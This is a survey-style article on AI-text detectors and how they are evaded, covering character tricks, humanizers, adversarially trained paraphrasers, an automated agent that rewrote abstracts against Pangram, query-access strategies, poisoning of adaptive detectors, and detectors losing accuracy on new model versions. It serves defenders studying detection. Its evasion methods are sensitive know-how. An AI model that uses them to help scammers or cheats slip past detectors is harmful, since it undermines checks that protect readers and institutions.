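Adding invisible characters to only the AI text raises the detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996. Adding them to the human text as well lowers it to 0.576, and the detector then flags 98% of the human documents. Human writing often picks up odd characters, reformatting and grammar corrections, so a test that alters only the AI text is misleading about how a detector will behave. Across both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack seemed to raise AUROC, but none still showed a significant gain once the human text had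 gone through the same change.

Defenders can undo character-level edits by cleaning the text before scoring it. Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned every detector to its original performance. Replacing look-alike letters with the originals recovered 86% to 104% of the original detection rate, and collapsing extra spaces recovered 90% to 100%. However, cleaning with the full Unicode list of confusable characters altered 15% of untouched documents and raised false positives for four detectors, while a hand-picked table of 47 characters altered 3% and did not raise them for any. Synonym swaps can't be undone this way, because the finished text doesn't show which words have changed.

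### Rewriting with and without a target

A rewording tool that isn't designed to evade detectors tends to leave its own fingerprint on the text. In one test in *Detecting the Machine*, light rewriting by a small model made AI text easier to detect. When Perrone and Romano had models rewrite their own output, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell only from 91.2% to 78.3%, and Binoculars' from 93.5% to 83.0%.

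Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing as a defense. They paraphrased suspicious documents before scoring them, reasoning that an attacker cannot control what the defender's paraphraser will do. This made detection worse. On 100 human and 100 AI documents, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser overwrote the differences that the detector relies on.

Paraphrasers trained against detectors can push detection close to zero. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that this evasion can carry over to other detectors. Training small models to evade Fast-DetectGPT cut that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35 and also cut Binoculars' from 0.66 to 0.34.

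A different type of detector remained accurate in the same experiment. It uses a neural network trained to tell human authors apart to compare the style of a suspect text with 100 samples of the model's ordinary output. Its AUROC was 0.97 before the evasion training and 0.96 after, even when the training targeted this detector directly. The most effective existing tool against it was a style-transfer program, which imitates the style of a sample text. The program cut the detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

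The style detector had an advantage because it had seen samples from the right model. To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave the same samples to a detector that compares meaning. Its AUROC averaged only 0.73, so the style signal seems to be real. However, the texts were all Reddit comments from fairly small models, and in practice a defender may not know which model to collect samples from.

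Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that imitates a particular person's style and learns to fool a detector trained on the rewriter's output. On single comments, it evaded every detector they tried, including the style-based one. Human and machine text became distinguishable again when more comments were examined together. Most other research on rewriting tests detection on one text at a time, so it probably understates how well a platform can detect AI text across many messages it knows are linked.

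### Why studies of humanizers disagree

Published tests of commercial humanizers have reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same detector, Pangram. Four of them are worth comparing in detail.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the output was. They then tested detectors on student essays rewritten by tools from the best tier. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector. Humanized text made up about 0.7% of the training set for their own detector. This text included human essays run through the humanizers, which they still labeled human so that the detector would learn to ignore the humanizers' traces.

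Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages, from reviews to novel excerpts, through one commercial humanizer. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different one in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either edit each abstract or write a new one from the article.

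In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) an OpenAI model on the complete works of one author at a time, and did no rewriting. Each of the 30 resulting models wrote one new excerpt of up to 450 words. For comparison, ordinary models wrote 150 excerpts from detailed instructions and samples of the authors' work.

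| Study | What hid the text | Detector | Caught before | Caught after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masrour and colleagues | Best-tier humanizers | Their own | 100% | 98% |
| | | GPTZero | 99.7% | 60% |
| | | Binoculars | 94% | 28% |
| Jabarian and Imas | One humanizer | Pangram | 98–100% | 95–100% |
| | | GPTZero | 93–100% | 23–74% |
| Karr and colleagues | Another humanizer | Pangram | 81–87% | 2–3% |
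| | | GPTZero | 56–62% | 4% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fine-tuning on one author | Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| | | GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

The ranges for Jabarian and Imas span different genres and generators, and those for Karr and colleagues span two time periods. Masrour and colleagues tested detectors at a 5% false-positive rate, which makes every detector look better than it would at the usual 1%.

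The choice of humanizer may explain much of the conflict. Jabarian and Imas used one from the tier whose output went into the training data for *DAMAGE*. Karr and colleagues used one from the lowest tier of that audit, which Masrour and colleagues left out of the training data because including all the tools raised their false-positive rate from about 3.5% to 6%. If Pangram trained its commercial detector in a similar way, the training data probably included plenty of text from the first humanizer and little or none from the second. This is my inference, and there is evidence against it, since Masrour and colleagues report that their detector also works on tools it never trained on. The humanizer and the detector also both had 19 months to change between the audit and the later test.

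Other differences between the two tests matter less. Abstracts are short and formal, but Pangram caught at least 95% of humanized product reviews, which are even shorter. Some abstracts began as human writing, but Pangram's average score also fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 out of 1 for those generated entirely by AI.

Fine-tuning changes a model's writing habits before it produces any text, whereas a humanizer has to remove those habits from a draft. For example, clichés explained about 16% of the link between detector scores and expert readers' preferences for the ordinary models' text, and almost none of it after fine-tuning. The strict threshold of 0.9 that Chakrabarty and colleagues used cannot account for the drop in detection, because Pangram missed at most 4% of ordinary AI text at that threshold in Jabarian and Imas's test. However, the 3% figure represents one excerpt out of 30, so the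 true rate could be as high as about 17%. None of these studies tested the method on phishing emails, which are very different from literary fiction.

Vendor ties don't explain the pattern well. Masrour and colleagues have an obvious interest in the result, but Jabarian and Imas also found Pangram robust and declared no conflicts. Jabarian's funding came from University of Chicago research centers and a Google Cloud program. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for API access, but their results are very bad for Pangram.

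Pangram says on its website that it catches more than 90% of text from every notable humanizer it tested, but the company's own figures should be treated with more caution. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist got Pangram to label AI text as human 86% of the time in a set of 588 samples. The journalist built the set around a weakness they had already found, so the 86% shows how badly the detector can do but is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

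*DAMAGE* also reports that training a detector on humanized text raised its false-positive rate. At its default threshold, the detector without this training caught 73% of humanized essays and wrongly flagged 0.3% of human ones. With the training, those figures rose to 97% and 3.4%. When both versions are set to a 5% false-positive rate, they catch 95.7% and 98.3% of humanized essays respectively, so much of the gain came with a looser threshold.

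Masrour and colleagues built a humanizer to evade their own detector by fine-tuning a model on examples that had slipped past it. The detector still caught 93% of the results at its default threshold. I think this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fine-tuning on past successes is a milder form of training than rewarding a rewriter each time it fools the detector. The experiment also covered only one round, whereas an evader can keep trying.

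### Edited human writing

Binoculars flagged 14% of the human documents that Shill and Nandi had paraphrased and 15% of the human texts that Perrone and Romano had a model rewrite. Shill and Nandi count the flagged documents as false accusations, while Perrone and Romano count the 85% that weren't flagged as misses. The two teams disagree about whether a detector should flag human text that has been rewritten.

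Commercial detectors flag such text much more readily. Karr and colleagues had the Google model lightly edit the abstracts, to mimic the help that many universities allow. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any unedited abstracts from the earlier period, so the editing alone caused the flags in that period. In the later period, Pangram flagged 74% of edited chemistry abstracts and 92% of edited theology abstracts. Both detectors gave higher scores to text with more long words and academic vocabulary.

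An author who used a model to polish an abstract they had written was therefore far more likely to be flagged than someone who generated the whole abstract and paid for a humanizer. None of these studies tested business messages, but if the same pattern holds there, a bank that uses an assistant to polish its customer notices would be flagged more often than a scammer who uses a humanizer. A defender could exempt polished text, but the detector would then probably miss some lightly edited scams as well.

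### What a rewrite costs

Most humanizers make the writing worse. Masrour and colleagues had an OpenAI model compare original passages with their humanized versions and pick the more fluent one. If humanizing did no harm, the model would pick each version about half the time. It picked the humanized version 26% of the time for the best tier of tools, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the worst. The worst tools added made-up citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences.

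Even a decent automated rewrite can change the facts. In the samples Jabarian and Imas printed, one rewrite turned a bill's defeat in a state senate vote into "a recent court loss", and another added a 2017 recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" to a short passage about respectful language. A propagandist may not care about such errors, but they matter more to a scammer whose message must have the right company name, amount or deadline. A script could restore those details after the rewrite.

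Fine-tuning avoids most of this damage. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to ones by human experts, with odds of about 1.9 to 1 on writing quality. Training and 100,000 words of raw output cost a median of $81 per author. A larger body of an author's work did not give better results. An evader would still have to collect enough human writing of the right kind, which is harder for a bank's messages to its customers than for published novels.

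Ordinary humanizers need no such preparation, but most of the subscriptions in the *DAMAGE* study limited how much text a customer could process each month. These limits hardly affect someone sending 50 messages, but they could slow down an operation that wants a separate rewrite of each of a million messages. An operation running its own paraphraser on an open-weight model would not face them.

Scanning is cheap per message too. At the 2025 prices Jabarian and Imas list, Pangram cost about $0.004 for an 80-word review and GPTZero about $0.01. Checking 100,000 messages of that length a day would cost roughly $380 with Pangram or $960 with GPTZero. But the defender has to pay to scan every message that arrives, while the evader pays only for the ones it sends.

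## Who wins when detectors and evaders take turns?

In tests so far, whoever moved last has usually won, and with an ordinary detector that is the evader. A company trains a detector, sells it and doesn't update it until the next version. Meanwhile, anyone can submit a text, see the result, edit the text and submit it again. The company can retrain on the texts that got through, but the evader can then start over against the new version. A detector that keeps learning from the texts it receives can regain the last move. This worked well in a 2026 experiment, but under conditions that many defenders won't have.

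Most tests of rewriting stop after one exchange between evaders and detectors. The PAN competitions have gone a little further, but only at about one exchange a year. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), their 2025 task had one group disguise AI texts to break another group's detectors.

### Spam filters went first

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). A spammer gains something each time a message gets through but loses something with every change, because an advertisement stuffed with odd words sells less. The spammer therefore disguises a message only if the gain exceeds the loss from the least damaging disguise that works.

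One test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The filter, a simple naive Bayes classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the spam messages. Then the simulated spammer added up to 20 words per message, choosing words that the filter associated with legitimate mail, and the filter missed all 481.

Dalvi and colleagues responded with a filter that accounts for such disguises. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced it by altering a more obvious one. When the spammer added words, the filter missed 93 spam messages and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones. When the spammer swapped synonyms instead, it missed 164, compared with the ordinary filter's 408. The new filter had a big advantage, though, because it was given exactly how the spammer chose changes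 and the penalty the spammer incurred for each one.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled. The words the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. After the spammer dropped them, the filter began counting them as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's results alternated between two levels from round to round. Similarly, an old AI fingerprint could become useful again after detectors stop looking for it and evaders stop removing it.

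### Why the order of moves matters

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a general model of this, in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" sees it and may alter the input. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because it predicts good results. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

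The school can plan for this by raising the bar. Suppose it wants families with at least 100 books, and a place is worth about as much to parents as 50 books cost. If the school requires just under 150 books, a family with 100 will buy enough to qualify, but a family with 90 won't, because the extra books would cost more than the place is worth. The rule sorts families correctly again, although some deserving families have to buy almost 50 useless books.

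That solution depends on books costing money. If they were free, every family would meet any threshold. Rewriting a text takes almost no effort, so a defender who raises the threshold for "human" mostly catches honest writers who don't know about it. Some parts of a message are harder to change. When Hardt and colleagues tested their model on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, they treated a link to malware as hard for the spammer to give up, because the message has no purpose without it. A scammer's link or payment account should therefore hold up better as evidence than the scammer's wording.

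In the books example the school always moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tune their messages to it. If the operator retrains it every couple of hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers in effect move first, because they have to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

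Zrnic and colleagues' model assumes that the operator learns the correct label for each item, so it doesn't establish that AI-text detectors only need to retrain more often. Mail providers get something like these labels when users report spam, but nobody tells a detector company who wrote the texts that customers submit. The company has to work out which humanizers are popular, generate text with them and train on that. Pangram describes its work as reacting to new models and humanizers, and it needed about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4, which nobody had designed to evade it.

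### Three rounds against an automated agent

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, ran this contest with current tools. Their human texts were abstracts of scientific papers from 2020, before ChatGPT. For the AI texts, an open-weight OpenAI model summarized each abstract and wrote a new one from the summary. The evader was an automated coding agent. It searched for a general strategy for rewriting abstracts, checking the detector's scores on its trial texts and revising until the detector classified most of them as human-written.

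Pangram caught 96% of the ordinary AI abstracts and 27% of the rewritten ones. These figures slightly overstate its detection rates, since Ren and colleagues counted a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a detection. Another model compared a sample of the agent's rewrites with their originals and found that most kept the content.

Outsiders can't retrain Pangram, so for the later rounds Ren and colleagues used their own classifier, a small language model trained to judge single sentences. For the first round, they had trained it only on ordinary AI text, and they tested it on the text that the agent had built to beat Pangram. They then retrained it with that text added and correctly labeled, and the agent attacked the new version. They repeated this for the third round. Alongside the classifier, they ran a detector that used test-time adaptation, which updates the detector with the unlabeled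 texts it receives in use.

| Detector and AI text | Detection rate | Human text wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram, ordinary AI abstracts | 96% | 0% |
| Pangram, rewritten abstracts | 27% | 0% |
| Retrained classifier, third round | 49.2% | about 11% |
| Test-time adaptation, third round | 99% | about 10% |

Ren and colleagues don't highlight the numbers in the last column, but these can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, which average the results on human and AI text. In the third round, the detector with test-time adaptation catches almost all the AI text, but it also flags about one human sentence in ten, far above the 1% that most uses require. Testing whole abstracts instead of single sentences would probably give better results. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer human sentences but miss more AI text, though the paper's headline comparison doesn't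 show by how much.

The agent's success also doesn't seem to depend on which model did the writing. When GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, used the strategy that had beaten Pangram, it also lowered the detection rate of Ren and colleagues' own classifiers. In a smaller test described in *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), an agent that could see a detector's score got two of five texts classified as "human" within twenty tries.

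### How a detector can learn from unlabeled text

Test-time adaptation needs a collection of text known to be human-written and a collection of new, unlabeled text that mixes human and AI writing. The detector looks for features that are common in the unlabeled text and rare in the human text.

Suppose a mail provider has 100 messages it knows people wrote and 200 new ones of unknown origin. Of the new ones, 150 come from a scam operation that runs every message through the same rewriting tool. The provider's old detector looks for a stock phrase, which the tool deletes. The phrase now appears in 2% of each group, so it no longer helps identify the scam messages.

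But the tool's messages have their own pattern, say ending with a short question. That ending appears in 4 of the known human messages and 142 of the new ones. If people had written all 200 new messages, the provider would expect about 8 to end that way, so roughly 134 or more must come from another source. Without any labels on the new messages, the provider can flag this ending, which catches 140 of the 150 scams and wrongly flags 2 of the 50 honest messages.

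A real classifier weighs many features at once. Ren and colleagues' version estimates what share of the new batch is human-written, sets aside that share of the most human-looking texts, trains on the rest as if they were labeled AI, and repeats. Each training run takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A lighter version, which updates on a stream of texts without full retraining, also adapted to the rewritten text.

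In the third round, the retrained classifier faced text that the agent had tuned against that exact classifier. The adaptive detector faced text tuned against its previous version, and it had already trained on a batch that included samples of the new text. When Ren and colleagues withheld that batch, the agent beat this type of detector too. So the gap between 49.2% and 99% mostly measures the advantage of moving last, which a defender gets only if the update happens before the texts have done their harm.

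The adaptive detector's advantage is also smaller against old attacks. On the RAID collection, with its fixed set of disguises mixed together, an ordinary classifier caught 95% of AI texts and the adaptive one 93%. When the disguise was swapping letters for look-alikes, the adaptive detector caught 100% and the ordinary one 60%. At their default thresholds, the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 25% of human writing in the mixed test and the adaptive one 18%.

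### What the method assumes

The method's first assumption is that the AI texts in a batch resemble each other. Ren and colleagues think they usually do, because so many people use the same few models. They mention two professors who caught students cheating and received apologies, an unusually large number of which contained the phrase "sincerely apologize".

The batch also needs enough AI text. In the three-round experiment, 75% of the sentences in the unlabeled training set were AI-generated. Ren and colleagues found that a small amount of the newest evasive text was enough, but the set in those tests also contained thousands of other AI sentences.

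Suppose an email provider receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are scams from a rewriting tool. About 93 of the scams end with a short question, and so do 4% of the 9,900 honest messages, or 396. The total is 489, compared with the 400 the provider would expect if people had written all the mail. A careful analyst might notice the excess, but only with a much larger sample of known human mail than 100 messages, which is too few to tell whether the normal rate is 4% or 5%. A filter that blocked every message with this ending would stop about four honest messages for every scam. When scams are this rare, the method may reveal that a campaign exists without showing which messages belong to it. It is better suited to examining a suspicious cluster of accounts than to filtering all incoming mail.

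Another assumption is that some classifier can tell human text from AI text. In these experiments one always could, even on single sentences, if it had trained on the right kind of text. If AI writing came to match human writing exactly, no classifier could detect the AI text in the batch.

The known human examples also have to resemble the human writing in the batch. Ren and colleagues took both from the same year and the same kind of document. If a defender's human examples are out of date or come from another setting, the method can flag honest writers as using AI because their text differs from those examples.

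### What an evader could do to the batch

A detector that learns from incoming text gives evaders a new way to attack it, because they write some of that text. An operation could use several rewriting methods at once so that no single habit stands out. It could send texts only to distort what the detector learns, an attack known as data poisoning. It could copy the quirks of some honest group, so that the detector starts flagging that group and the defender has to make it less strict. AI text could also get into the collection of supposedly human examples, deliberately or by accident.

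There is some evidence on the first of these. In the later rounds, the unlabeled set mixed text from several rewriting strategies, and the detector still caught 99%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning might work but did not test it.

They also held the batch fixed while the agent attacked the adaptive detector, and refreshed it only after the agent had succeeded. They consider this conservative because a detector that keeps changing should be harder to optimize against. That seems right for an evader who only edits texts and watches the score, but the agent had no chance to manipulate the batch, which the detector's robustness depends on. The 99% is therefore good evidence that the detector works against evaders who don't know it adapts, but weaker evidence that it works against those who do.

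### Does each round cost the evader more?

The agent needed 10 candidate strategies to beat Pangram, 15 to beat the classifier in the second round and 35 in the third. Earlier ways of running the agent also stopped working, so the researchers had to change their approach. They present this as an anecdotal sign that each retraining made the detector harder to beat.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the evidence is weak. The first target was a commercial detector and the later ones were the researchers' own, so the rise from 10 to 15 attempts compares different kinds of detector. The rise from 15 to 35 is more informative, although it may come from a single run. If the number kept doubling, the tenth round would take about 4,500 attempts, which might deter a small operation. Three rounds are too few to tell whether it would keep doubling or level off.

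Thirty-five attempts is still little work for an automated agent, while a defender responding in the ordinary way has to notice the new text, collect samples, confirm that a model wrote them, retrain, and check that false positives haven't risen.

Thorat and Caines (2025) argue in *DACTYL* that an endless cycle is no reason to give up on detection, since researchers have been chasing evolving social media bots since 2010. Thorat and Caines think the aim should be a detector that lasts "a (hopefully) considerable amount of time". That standard is sensible but doesn't specify how long, and laboratory games can't settle the question because their rounds don't correspond to any fixed length of time. An agent could finish all three rounds in a few days, and a real operation might not start one for a year. There is little direct evidence of how people adapt outside the laboratory, and *The Emerging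 AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the same contest in academic publishing, reaches that conclusion about its own field.

### Query access sets the evader's speed

The agent could improve its strategy only because it could see the detector's response. In an early study of this problem in spam filtering, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many yes-or-no answers a spammer would need from a filter to disguise a message with few changes. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them with an automatic procedure. A typical run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer tried. More than half of the resulting disguises were within 17% of the fewest changes possible.

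Ren and colleagues' agent tested each candidate on 15 texts, for a total of 150 scored texts in the first round, 225 in the second and 525 in the third. The comparison with Lowd and Meek is rough, because they were looking for the smallest change that would disguise one message. The agent also saw scores, which give more information than a yes or no, and a language model has already learned a lot about how people write from its training. Still, the agent used only a few hundred scores to find a strategy that also worked on new abstracts.

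At that scale, price isn't much of a barrier. Pangram's developer plan was listed at $100 a month for 2,000 queries, or five cents each. All three rounds would have used 900 queries, less than half of one month's allowance. Pangram 4, released on July 29, 2026, after the versions that Ren and colleagues tested, raised the price per word tenfold, according to *Pangram 4 alternatives* (Kira, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. Even then, the 900 checks would cost roughly $450. A higher price may deter students more than organized scammers.

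Stricter limits would slow evaders down more. A detector's operator could show a verdict without a score, cap checks per customer, or give access only to vetted institutions. An evader would then have to guess or practice on a substitute detector. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this situation with a Contestant who must estimate the classifier from examples. In the tweet experiment by Emmery and colleagues, a disguise developed against a poorly matched substitute lost most of its effect.

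Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because details of a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn them from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues warned. Lowd and Meek, for example, imagined a spammer testing messages against a private mail filter by opening an account that the filter protects. Evaders can also run open-source detectors such as Binoculars privately, as often as they like. Restricting access to other detectors would shut out teachers, editors and people who want to check their own writing before someone accuses them of using AI.

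A company that keeps its detector public can at least watch how customers use it. If someone submits the same 15 texts in dozens of slightly different versions, unlike a teacher checking a stack of essays, the company could slow or close that account. Those submissions also give the company samples of the evader's newest text before the campaign starts. A detector with test-time adaptation could learn from them, although the evader could avoid this by practicing on an open-source detector first.

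## How long does a detector last when no one is attacking it?

Detectors stop working even when nobody is trying to beat them. AI companies keep releasing models that write differently from the ones a detector learned from, and people's writing changes too. In the most detailed test so far, an out-of-date detector kept catching most text from most new models but failed almost completely on two of them.

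### One journal, 23 models

That test comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT. Each of 23 model versions reduced the abstracts to lists of key points, then expanded the lists into new abstracts. Fourteen of the versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba (the Qwen models). The oldest dated from June 2023 and the newest from August 2026. The set has no Google models, and Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's because of the company's requirements.

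The researchers fine-tuned each detector from RoBERTa, a small language model, on pairs of human and rewritten abstracts. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate group of human abstracts. They also converted typographic details such as curly quotation marks into plain characters, so that formatting would not reveal which abstracts were rewritten. Detection was easier than it is for most detectors because the training and test texts were of the same kind.

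Nakajima and Mizuno compared four ways of maintaining a detector. A detector trained on the version it was judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites across the 23 versions. One trained on that version and all the company's earlier ones caught a median of 99.3%.

Detectors in use often face text from a new model before anyone has collected samples of it, so the third method used only the company's earlier versions. Twenty of the 23 versions had predecessors. For 18 of these, the detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. It caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released a year later.

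The fourth method was to train a detector on one old version and never update it. A detector trained on the June 2023 GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. But one trained on the September 2024 Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

Age alone explains little of this. GPT-5 came out only four months after GPT-4.1, the version before it in the test. Large engineering changes did not always matter either. Meta adopted a new architecture for Llama 4, but detectors trained on earlier versions still caught 99.2% of its rewrites.

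The two collapses also did not depend on the 1% threshold, the type of detector or the wording of the request. The table shows the share of rewrites caught by detectors trained only on earlier versions.

| Test | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test, 1% false positives | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| 5% false positives | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5% false positives | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Detector that only counts words | 4.4% | 1.8% |
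| Main request, 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Request for academic language, 500 abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Request for clearer writing, 500 abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

Allowing five times as many false positives raised detection of GPT-5 to 57.9% but barely improved detection of Muse-Glimmer. The GPT-5 rate might be enough for a mail filter that also weighs other signals.

### Vocabulary distance

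Nakajima and Mizuno attribute the pattern to each model version favoring certain words. If two versions favor the same ones, a detector trained on either should catch both. To test this, they counted how often each version used every word and compared the versions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two versions' word frequencies and calculates how far each version is from that average. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

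Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". If one picks "show" 60% of the time and the other 40%, the divergence is about 0.03. If those figures are 90% and 10%, it is about 0.53. A detector that learned to treat "reveal" as a mark of AI would do fairly well in the first case and badly in the second.

Across all 253 pairs, the more two versions diverged, the less a detector trained on one tended to catch of the other. The rank correlation was -0.85, where -1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. It was still -0.80 after adjusting for the time between releases, the companies involved and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessor's.

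A defender could use this divergence as an early warning, because measuring it takes only a sample of the new model's text. Nobody has yet shown that it works as a forecast, though. Nakajima and Mizuno calculated it for models whose results they already had, and those results included only two large failures. They also note that the correlation does not establish cause.

Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) measured 80 features of style and grammar in text covering seven models, four kinds of writing and six ways of prompting. Detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data and much worse on other text. Changes in features such as verb tense and pronoun use were correlated with the losses in some tests, but no single feature was correlated with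 them in every test. The results also mean that a detector can lose accuracy when people change how they prompt, even if no new model appears.

Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's newest in the PNAS test, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A defender therefore cannot just replace old training data with new, because old models, especially open-weight ones, can stay in use for years.

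### Covering every model at once

One remedy is to keep a detector for each model version and flag a text if any of them fires. With all 23 running, this caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a higher share of every other version's, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If 23 detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, made unrelated mistakes, they would together flag about 21%. The actual rate was lower because their mistakes overlapped somewhat.

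The alternative is a single detector trained on text from all 23 versions. This pooled detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and typically missed 2.8% of a version's rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though its training data included some Muse-Glimmer rewrites. It was trained on only about 140 examples from each version, because each training paper contributed one rewrite, drawn at random from the 23 versions. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on every available rewrite, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's.

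They also tried a compromise, which was to keep the 23 detectors but set one threshold for the whole group.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one shared threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

The shared threshold has half as many misses as the pooled detector and a slightly higher false-positive rate, so the choice is less stark than the first and last rows suggest. However, it requires running 23 detectors on every text and still misses one in six rewrites by the newest model.

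All three screens had examples of Muse-Glimmer to learn from. A pooled detector built before its release would have missed more than half of its rewrites, even if trained on the other 22 versions. Text from other companies' models did not help with GPT-5 either. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three companies had a detection rate of 26.7%, against 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions.

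### A commercial detector and GPT-5.4

Commercial detectors train on far more text than this, so they might handle new models better. Nakajima and Mizuno tested one, Pangram 3.3.2, on 400 rewrites from each version and 5,000 human abstracts. It flagged only one of the human abstracts, but it labeled about a third of the rewrites as fully human-written. That share was 6.5% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Version 3.3.2 dates from May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer, but newer models were not consistently harder for it to catch. Its miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

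Ren and colleagues caught Pangram failing on a newly released model. The company released Pangram 3.2 on February 27, 2026 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days later. Shortly afterward, Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite 100 scientific abstracts from 2010, with no attempt at evasion. Pangram labeled 34% of the rewrites as AI-generated or AI-assisted and the rest as fully human. It was nearly perfect on older models and made no mistakes on the human originals. When they repeated the test with the version Pangram released in May, detection had risen sharply.

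The repair therefore took between eight and twelve weeks, which is the clearest measured repair time for a commercial detector. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, before the repair arrived, and the three GPT-5.6 models in late June.

Pangram's own figure for GPT-5.4 is much higher. *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) appeared the day after the model's release, and Ren and colleagues cite a detection rate of 99.5% from the company at about that time. They could not explain the difference but suggest that their texts may have differed in length, or that their prompt and abstracts may have been unlike Pangram's training data. Chance cannot account for the gap, since even with only 100 abstracts, the true rate for text like theirs is unlikely to be above about 44%.

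Pangram's later statements support the idea that version 3.2 had trouble with new models. When the company announced version 3.3, it reported a threefold improvement in detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7. If those figures refer to the share of texts caught, version 3.2 caught at most a third of the GPT-5.5 Pro texts and less than a quarter of the Claude ones in the company's own tests.

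Pangram had stronger evidence of success with GPT-5. On the day the model was released, Emi (2025) wrote in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that Pangram reliably detected its text without having trained on it. This is a vendor's claim, but it is consistent with the low miss rate that Nakajima and Mizuno found a year later.

The same release can evade one detector and not another. The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on earlier OpenAI models failed on GPT-5, while Pangram may never have had trouble with it. Pangram missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts, but Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught at least 85% of its rewrites after training on versions up to GPT-5.2. A defender therefore cannot rely on another team's test to learn whether their own detector fails on a new model.

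### Human writing changes too

A new AI model mostly lowers the detection rate, while changes in human writing raise the false-positive rate because the detector flags unfamiliar human text as AI text.

Ren and colleagues tested this on older abstracts, since nobody can be sure which texts written after 2022 are free of AI. They treated 2010 as the year language models became common and trained a detector on human abstracts from that year only. They then tested it on abstracts from later years up to 2020, which people almost certainly wrote. The detector recognized 85.9% of sentences from 2010 as human but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its false-positive rate rose from about 14% to 27%. Because it judged single sentences at a default threshold, the increase matters more than the rates themselves.

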